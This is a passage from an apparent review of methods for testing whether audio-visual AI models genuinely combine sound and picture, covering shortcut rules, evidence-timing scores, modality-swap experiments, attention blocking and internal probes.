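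Madaan and colleagues judge that earlier measures of this kind don't scale to recent benchmarks and models. Some of these, such as MM-SHAP and InterSHAP, rate individual image regions and words using Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit for a result among its contributors. Madaan and colleagues instead use shuffling, which needs only four runs per item. Shuffling shows how much a model depends on each input, but not whether it adds up separate clues or reasons about them jointly. For example, shuffling either channel lowers an ideal model's score from 100% to 50% on both the cook item and the lamp item.

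Lin and colleagues use a measure that does separate them, though they developed it for training. It compares how likely the model is to produce a given answer under four conditions:

interaction = log p(both) − log p(sound) − log p(picture) + log p(neither)

The next table applies it to an ideal model's probability of giving the correct answer, with logarithms to base 2.

| Case | Neither | Sound | Picture | Both | Interaction |
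|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or cat, seen and heard | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | −1 |
| Is the voice right? | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | +1 |
| State and colour | 25% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 |

The measure is positive for the lamp question, zero for the cook question, which combines two separate facts, and negative when the channels repeat each other. For an ideal model, its average over many questions equals synergy minus redundancy. The logarithms are essential because the same sum with plain percentages gives the cook question +25 (100 − 50 − 50 + 25), which would look like an interaction.

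In Lin and colleagues' training method, the model always has the full video, and the four conditions differ in which written clues it also gets. Their program calculates the interaction for each token (a word or part of one) in the model's response, then gives more credit to tokens that the two sets of clues support jointly. The trained model scored 42.5% on OmniReasoningBench, compared with 39.2% for a version trained without the interaction term. The term seems to help, but it also raised the score on OmniVideoBench from 45.4% to 50.0%. A model can answer many of those questions without sound, so some of the improvement may be general rather than specific to joint reasoning. Lin and colleagues also warn that the measure "does not certify reasoning-step correctness".

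Crossed items make additive projection practical again. Two sounds and two pictures share one question and one set of options, so four runs cover every pairing. If a model's scores for each option are available, a tester can calculate the projection for every set of four and check whether the model would still answer correctly with the projected scores.

### Rules that join a word and an object

A model that passes all these tests has used an interaction, but the interaction may be shallow. For example, Dancette and colleagues describe a rule that answers "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. A model using this rule passes removal tests and can also beat the either-channel score, since neither the word "sport" nor the racket is enough to produce the answer.

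The rule can even register as an interaction under additive projection. Suppose one question in ten is about a sport, one picture in ten shows a racket, and a model answers sports questions with "tennis" if there is a racket and "baseball" if there isn't. For a sports question with a racket, the projected score is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19 for "tennis" and 0.9 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.81 for "baseball". The projection changes the model's answer from "tennis", which is right, to "baseball", which is wrong. It would do the same for a model that had reasoned about the scene.

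To find such rules, Dancette and colleagues reduced each training example in VQA v2 to a list of the words in the question, the objects a detector found in the picture, and the answer. A program then searched for combinations that appeared in roughly eight or more examples and predicted the answer at least 30% of the time. It found 1.12 million rules, about 90% of which combined words with objects. In the validation set, which the program hadn't searched, the tennis rule matched 291 questions and was right on 99% of them.

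The researchers then collected the 63,298 validation questions on which every matching rule gives a wrong answer and called this set VQA-CE, for counterexamples. On another 147,681 questions, at least one matching rule gives the right answer.

| Model | All questions | Counterexamples | At least one rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules themselves | 42.3% | 0% | 61.1% |
| Question only | 44.1% | 11.6% | 58.6% |
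| UpDown | 63.5% | 33.9% | 76.7% |
| BLOCK | 63.9% | 32.9% | 77.7% |
| ViLBERT | 67.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |

UpDown, BLOCK and ViLBERT, all from before 2020, use both the question and the picture. Each loses around 30 points on the counterexamples. BLOCK combines the two inputs in a more elaborate way than UpDown, and it scores slightly higher overall but slightly lower on the counterexamples. A more powerful method of combining inputs may simply be better at learning rules.

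The 30 points don't measure how much the models rely on rules, because the counterexamples include fewer questions with common answers such as "yes" and "no" and may be harder for other reasons. Individual rules provide better evidence. One predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the picture contains a skateboard. It applied to 31 validation questions and was wrong on four. UpDown and ViLBERT gave the rule's answer on all 31, while the question-only model never did. The researchers picked this rule from a huge number because it matched the models' answers so well, so some of the agreement could be coincidence, but a model that understood the four exceptions would not have answered "skateboarding" on them.

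Methods for reducing bias barely helped. Dancette and colleagues tested seven methods that had improved the UpDown model on VQA-CP, a benchmark where the common answers differ between training and test. On the counterexamples, the methods' effects ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.5.

Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, explain why a method can succeed on one test and fail on others. VQA-CP penalises only one shortcut, guessing the answer from the type of question. Their benchmark, VQA-VS, tests nine shortcuts separately. Four use only the question, two use only objects in the picture, and three use both.

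Si and colleagues, for instance, build the test for question type plus object by labeling every item with its question type and the object most strongly associated with its answer. They then group items with the same label, such as "what color" with a potted plant. If one or a few answers dominate a group, the items with rare answers go into the test. An answer counts as rare if it has fewer than 1.2 times the average number of items per answer.

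Suppose the 100 items in the potted plant group have the answer "green" 80 times, "red" 10 times and "white" 10 times. The average is 33 items per answer, so the cut-off is 40, and the 20 red and white items go into the test. A model that always answers "green" for this group will get all 20 wrong. Unlike VQA-CP, the benchmark keeps the natural mix of answers in the training data, so models have no reversed pattern to exploit. But unusual answers may include more labelling mistakes, which would lower the scores of good models too.

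Si and colleagues found that methods designed for one shortcut didn't work across all nine tests. One method that did well on VQA-CP improved the UpDown model on only a few of them. A model that improves on all nine is more likely to have learned the intended task, though it could still rely on a shortcut the tests don't cover.

The builder of an audio-visual benchmark could search for rules in the same way, using a sound detector's output in place of the words. The search would need a large set of training questions, such as the 112,000 that OmniQA produced, because a benchmark of 1,000 items contains too few repeats to reveal the rules. For each strong rule, the builder would then look for exceptions, such as a crowd that roars at a save. These may be rare in ordinary footage, so the builder may have to film them.

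## Checking whether the model used the evidence

A model that applies a rule such as "a goalmouth plus a roar means a goal" can answer without tracking when anything happened. One way to detect this shortcut is to ask for the times of its evidence. EvaOmni, by Hu and colleagues, requires a model to return its answer with the start and end times of the sounds and sights that support it. A program then compares these times with the intervals that the question writers marked.

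### Two scores for evidence

The more lenient of EvaOmni's two main evidence scores is coverage:

coverage = (s / 2) × (sound segments hit / sound segments marked + picture segments hit / picture segments marked)

Here s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model hits a marked segment if any interval it names in that channel overlaps the segment at all. The stricter score is the bottleneck score:

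bottleneck = s × min(sound overlap, picture overlap)

A channel's overlap is the time that the model's intervals share with the marked ones, divided by the total time that either set covers.

Suppose that in the invented parcel video, the colleague says "York" from 12 to 14 seconds, the woman labels the red parcel from 10 to 16 seconds, and the camera shows the price list from 40 to 44 seconds. A model correctly answers £6, and names 11 to 15 seconds for the sound and 10 to 20 seconds for the picture. It hits the only sound segment and one of the two picture segments, so its coverage is 75%. The sound overlap is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%, and the picture overlap is 6 ÷ 14 = 43%, so the bottleneck score is 43%. If the model had answered £9, its coverage and bottleneck score would both be zero.

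A model could get full coverage by citing the whole video as evidence. In a one-minute clip, this would give a bottleneck score of only 3%, because the spoken word takes up two of the 60 seconds. But when the evidence is short, the bottleneck score also drops sharply for small timing errors. A model that places the word "York" at 13 to 15 seconds instead of 12 to 14 gets a sound overlap of 33%.

Hu and colleagues tested 24 models, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest overall on all three measures. The hardest level has 153 questions that need several linked steps, evidence at least four minutes apart, or at least five separate pieces of evidence.

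| | Questions | Accuracy | Coverage | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | All | 79.4% | 70.8% | 35.1% |
| | Hardest level | 79.1% | 49.1% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | All | 58.2% | 45.7% | 14.4% |
| | Hardest level | 56.2% | 35.9% | 7.8% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | All | 56.8% | 48.4% | 20.5% |
| | Hardest level | 45.1% | 29.6% | 6.7% |
| Human experts | All | 96.8% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| | Hardest level | 94.4% | 93.8% | 93.0% |

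Wrong answers score zero, so dividing the bottleneck score by accuracy gives the average score for correct answers. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, this average fell from 58% on the easiest level to 16% on the hardest, while accuracy fell by only six points.

The human figure works out at 97%, which is surprisingly high because a one-second error at one end of a ten-second interval lowers the overlap to about 90%. The participants hadn't written the questions, but they must have shared the writers' conventions about where a piece of evidence starts and stops. The models had only an instruction to keep their intervals precise and minimal, so different conventions may explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a fall to 16%.

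### Guessing, bad timing or hindsight

A correct answer with poor intervals could be a lucky guess. The model could also have used the right evidence but been poor at identifying when it occurred, or chosen its answer some other way and then named plausible intervals. Hu and colleagues' failure analysis helps distinguish these explanations but doesn't settle which is correct.

Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 38% of all questions correctly while at least one of its two overlaps was below half. Its wrong answers limit how many of these correct answers could be lucky guesses. If the questions have four options and the model guesses blindly when it doesn't know, about 21% wrong answers imply about 7% lucky ones. If it always narrows the options to two before guessing, they imply about 21%. Either kind of guessing would leave much of the 38% unexplained.

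Bad timing explains much of the rest on easy questions. On the easiest level, the intervals the model gave with its correct answers touched 98% of the marked segments, so they were nearly always in roughly the right places. On the hardest level, they touched 62%. The model often omitted evidence altogether on that level, perhaps because it had ruled out the wrong options without needing every clue.

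The hardest explanation to exclude is that the model chose its answer first and found supporting intervals afterward, which the required format allows because it puts the answer before the intervals. Hu and colleagues' single-channel runs also suggest that a model can name reasonable intervals without knowing the answer. With the picture alone, MiMo-V2.5 scored 26.8%, close to chance, so most of its correct answers were probably guesses. Its coverage was 9.3%. Without sound, coverage can't exceed half the accuracy, so the model hit about 69% of the marked picture segments on the questions it got right (2 × 9.3 ÷ 26.8). The question often describes the moment it is about, and finding that moment is easier than working out the answer.

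Hu and colleagues also gave two models the marked times, with a written description of the evidence at each. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 81.6% for MiMo-V2.5 and from 58.2% to 85.1% for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. This intervention shows that the marked evidence helps. But a description such as "the colleague says York" also tells the model what it would otherwise have to make out from the audio, so the gain doesn't show that finding the right moment was the only difficulty.

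A model may find the right evidence and still not use it. In one case from *SleuthVLM* (2026), the answer depended on which sentence someone was speaking at 5:19. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the audio, a transcript and search tools, and it found all the evidence over 27 turns. In its explanation, it cited 5:19 but quoted a sentence that had ended at 5:14, and it answered "Money" instead of "Business". A model with the same transcript and tools but no audio answered correctly in five turns.

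Hu and colleagues acknowledge that overlap in time doesn't show that a model understood the evidence or used it to reach its answer. A more direct test, which they don't report, would be to blank out the intervals a model names and run the model again, then do the same with random intervals of equal length. If blanking out the named intervals changes the answer no more often than blanking out random ones, the model probably didn't depend on the evidence it named.

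### What written reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before answering. The Mirage experiments by Asadi and colleagues are a strong argument against treating this text as a record of what the models saw and heard. When the researchers withheld the images, the models still wrote visual descriptions that were not noticeably different from those written with images. The models often left out the clue in the question that may have led them to the answer, and instead described a picture from which the answer would follow.

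In one experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a medical image it hadn't received, repeating the request 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Its diagnoses leaned heavily towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. The text-only model they trained on chest X-ray questions also wrote explanations comparable to the reference ones.

Removing the image changed the writing very little, so a fluent visual explanation doesn't prove that a model used a picture. This doesn't mean that models ignore pictures when they have them, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly don't claim that.

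Written reasoning is more useful as evidence of failure than of success. If a model describes a cello while only a trumpet is playing, its text reveals an error that a correct final answer might have hidden. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors by having models compare similar images. They found that models sometimes miss a visual difference, and that their reasoning sometimes doesn't match what they had perceived.

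### Making sound and picture disagree

Instead of asking a model which channel it used, a tester can change one channel and see whether the answer changes. Ma and Lin take two clips that share a question about the sound but have different answers, then combine each picture with each soundtrack. For every combination, they measure the model's preference for one answer over the other:

m = log p(first answer) − log p(second answer)

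The sound effect is the average change in m when the sound is swapped, and the picture effect is the average change when the picture is swapped. The shortcut index is the absolute value of the picture effect divided by the sum of the absolute values of both effects. For a question about sound, the index should be zero.

The table gives invented values of m for the question "Is there a cello sound?", with "yes" as the first answer.

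| Picture | Sound | Model that only listens | Model that weighs both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cello | Cello | +4 | +4 |
| Cello | Trumpet | −4 | 0 |
| Trumpet | Cello | +4 | 0 |
| Trumpet | Trumpet | −4 | −4 |

Both models are right about the original clips, in the first and last rows. But the listening model has a sound effect of 8 and a picture effect of 0, so its index is 0. The other model's effects are both 4, so its index is 0.5.

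The real models were close to 0.5 on questions about musical performances. When the picture and sound supported different answers, the main model's written answer followed the sound only 43% of the time. This is causal evidence about the inputs because Ma and Lin changed only the picture.

They also tried rewarding models during training for good written descriptions of the input, scored by a judge model. In the three versions they tested fully, the picture's effect on answers about sound increased, so better descriptions are evidently not a reliable sign that a model has started using the sound. Training on the swapped clips themselves, with the sound determining the correct answer, worked much better. On held-out test questions, it cut the index by 60% and raised the share of answers that followed the sound by 13.7 percentage points.

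*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) adds text as a third source of evidence. The benchmark, OMD-Bench, uses 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog or someone playing the guitar. Each item starts with a video, an audio recording and a written description of the same subject. To answer the question, the model must recognise the subject and recall a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar has. People could recognise the subject from any one source alone about 93% to 95% of the time, so the three sources should be roughly equally informative.

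The researchers then replaced every subset of the three with material about something else, which gives eight versions of each question. With 255 questions and two sets of media, one real and one AI-generated, there are 4,080 items. The options include the right answer, three answers that would be right for other subjects, and a refusal to answer.

The test covered ten models, all now old. Replacing the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average, replacing the video lowered it by 6.1, and replacing the sound barely changed it. When only one channel still matched the original subject, models were right 79.6% of the time if that channel was the text, 68.7% if it was the video and 36.4% if it was the sound.

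Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that the preference for text may arise partly because the written descriptions are richer. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) reduces this problem by converting written prompts to speech, so that either of two contradictory statements can appear as text or audio. It also tests both orders. The audio models it tested still favoured the text. For a benchmark about sight and sound, though, the gap between 68.7% and 36.4% matters more than the role of text.

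Al Nazi and colleagues also report, based on Shapley values, that sound harmed the performance of seven of the ten models. This claim is weak because it depends heavily on comparing items where only the sound is intact with items where nothing is. The correct response is almost always the factual answer when only the sound is intact, and almost always a refusal when nothing is. A model that refused every time would therefore score far worse with intact sound, even though the sound hadn't affected its responses.

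The refusal results have a similar complication, because the benchmark usually counts refusing to answer as wrong even when it seems sensible, such as when the screen shows a dog, the soundtrack has a bell and the text describes thunder. The models' failures are clearer on items where all three channels had been replaced, for which people judged refusal correct about 98% of the time. The best model refused on about 81% of these items, and VideoLLaMA2 on about 15%. Gemini 2.5 was still 97% confident in its responses on the AI-generated set.

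Asking models to reason step by step didn't reliably make them more cautious. It brought the refusal rates of eight models closer to human rates overall. But Gemini 2.0's refusal rate on fully replaced items fell from 81% to 51%, while its accuracy on intact items rose from 90% to 96%.

### Blocking the path from sound and picture to answer

Researchers can also examine a model's internal values. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) distinguishes observational methods, which read these values, from interventional ones, which change them during a run. Observational methods can show that information about a sound is present in the model, but showing that the answer depends on that information requires changing it.

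Suharitdamrong and colleagues intervened on attention, the mechanism by which each position in a model's input draws information from earlier positions. They used items from AV-SpeakerBench, whose questions point to a moment in one channel and ask about the other. The main model was the 3B version of Qwen2.5-Omni. They blocked selected connections in seven neighbouring layers at a time, then measured the relative change in the probability of the model's answer:

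change = (probability with block − normal probability) / normal probability

If the model normally gives its answer a probability of 0.8, and a block lowers this to 0.4, the change is −50%.

Blocking the route from the picture or sound to the question text lowered the probability in the middle layers. Blocking the route from the question text to the final position, where the model produces its answer, lowered it in later layers. Blocking the direct route from the picture or sound to the final position made little difference. The evidence therefore seems to reach the answer through the question text.

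Measuring attention alone would have been misleading, because it would have suggested that the model was checking the picture one last time. Attention from the final position to the video was much higher from layer 31 onwards, but the extra attention went to a few positions that attract it whatever they contain. When the researchers blocked attention from all the text to both video and audio in layers 31 to 35, accuracy barely changed, from 42.2% to 42.5%.

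This is causal evidence that particular connections affect the model's answer. But like a channel-removal test, it can't distinguish reasoning from a shallow rule that uses both channels, such as the one about a goalmouth and a roar.

Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, applied the same technique to descriptions instead of multiple-choice answers. They asked the same small model to describe what it saw and heard in 500 clips, half of them with the soundtrack swapped. On the original clips, preventing the model from drawing on the audio as it wrote did not make its descriptions of the sound worse. The model could infer the sounds from the picture. On the swapped clips, blocking the picture in the deeper layers improved its descriptions of the sound.

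The two studies disagree about which layers use the picture. Suharitdamrong and colleagues find that neither channel contributes in the last layers, and suggest that deep layers may only have seemed important in the other study because of those attention-attracting positions. That can't be the whole explanation, since blocking the picture in those layers changed what the model wrote. The results more likely differ because the tasks did. A model choosing one letter can gather its evidence early, while a model writing a description may return to the picture for each new word.

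Models don't always favour the video when it conflicts with the sound. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) tests nine models on clips with mismatched sound and video, and traces each generated word to the inputs that contributed to it. Six models mentioned the audible event often enough to analyse, and in all six the words describing it came more from the sound than from the video. But some of those six, and several others, more often described only what was visible.

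### Reading the evidence from internal activity

A model's internal values may contain evidence that never reaches its answer. Selvakumar and colleagues decoded the values at the audio positions into words and found names of sound sources, such as "drill" and "keyboard". On clips with swapped soundtracks, the decoded words scored 61.4% for capturing the actual sounds, compared with 23% for the model's written descriptions. The figures aren't quite comparable, because a long list of decoded words has more chances to include the right one than a short description.

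In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap using questions with false details. One question asks what colour a woman's dress is when a man faces someone in a maroon shirt. The false version says the shirt is blue, and the correct response is that a visual detail in the question is wrong. Seven of eight open models each chose that response for at most 16.2% of false visual details, and the equivalent response for at most 6.6% of false details about sound.

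Probes trained on the models' internal values detected false visual details with up to 86% accuracy in the models in the overall comparison. But a classifier using only word counts from the questions reached 73%, so some false details were detectable from the wording. After the researchers removed the signal that the text could predict, the probes scored 77% to 81% for visual details. For details about sound they scored 65% to 70%, no better than the 71% from word counts. The evidence that models detect a conflict but don't act on it is therefore much stronger for sight than for sound.

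Nguyen and colleagues then added the probe's signal to the model's scores for each option. Balanced accuracy, which gives true and false versions equal weight, rose by 9.9 points, while performance on ordinary questions fell by three points. The signal is therefore good enough to improve the answers. But adding the output of any accurate classifier should help, so the gain isn't evidence that the model would have used the signal by itself.

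A probe that detected whether a model was ignoring the picture would be more useful to a benchmark builder, because it could flag individual answers. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried to train one for image-and-text models. Nobody can directly observe whether an answer used the image, so they ran each question with and without it. They labelled the response given with the image "mirage-like" if both responses had the same answer and similar wording, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They left out unclear cases.

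To keep the probe from learning the question's topic, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write four paraphrases of each question. They then looked for cases where the same image and nearly the same question produced one response of each kind.

A simple probe of the models' internal values, trained on these pairs from three benchmarks together, was right 72% of the time for one model and 61% for the other. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier that saw only the words of the responses reached 65% and 52%. The internal values therefore contain some information beyond the wording, but it adds only about seven to nine percentage points of accuracy.

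Another version of the probe, which used the difference between the model's internal values in runs with and without the image, reached 92% and 77%. These results are less impressive than they look, because the labels also come from comparing those two runs. If a model answers the question in one run and outputs that it can't see anything in the other, its internal values will naturally differ.

A more basic weakness is that the labels can be wrong. A model may guess "yes" without an X-ray and then correctly answer "yes" after examining it. If the two responses are worded similarly, the second is labeled mirage-like even though the model used the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their central claim as correlational because they didn't test whether changing the internal signal changed the answer.

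The researchers also suggest that models answer without images in two ways. In one, the text makes the answer likely and the model ignores vision. In the other, the model builds a false internal picture and reasons from it. As evidence, they measured how much the question raises the log-probability of the correct answer, compared with a prompt containing only "What is the answer?" For the smaller model, the average change was +1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. VQA-RAD's wording therefore didn't help on average, yet mirage-like responses were still common. This fits the idea of a false internal picture, but repeated guesses of "yes" or "no" could produce much the same result. The researchers treat the distinction as a hypothesis, and testing it would require altering the supposed picture inside the model to see whether the answer changes.
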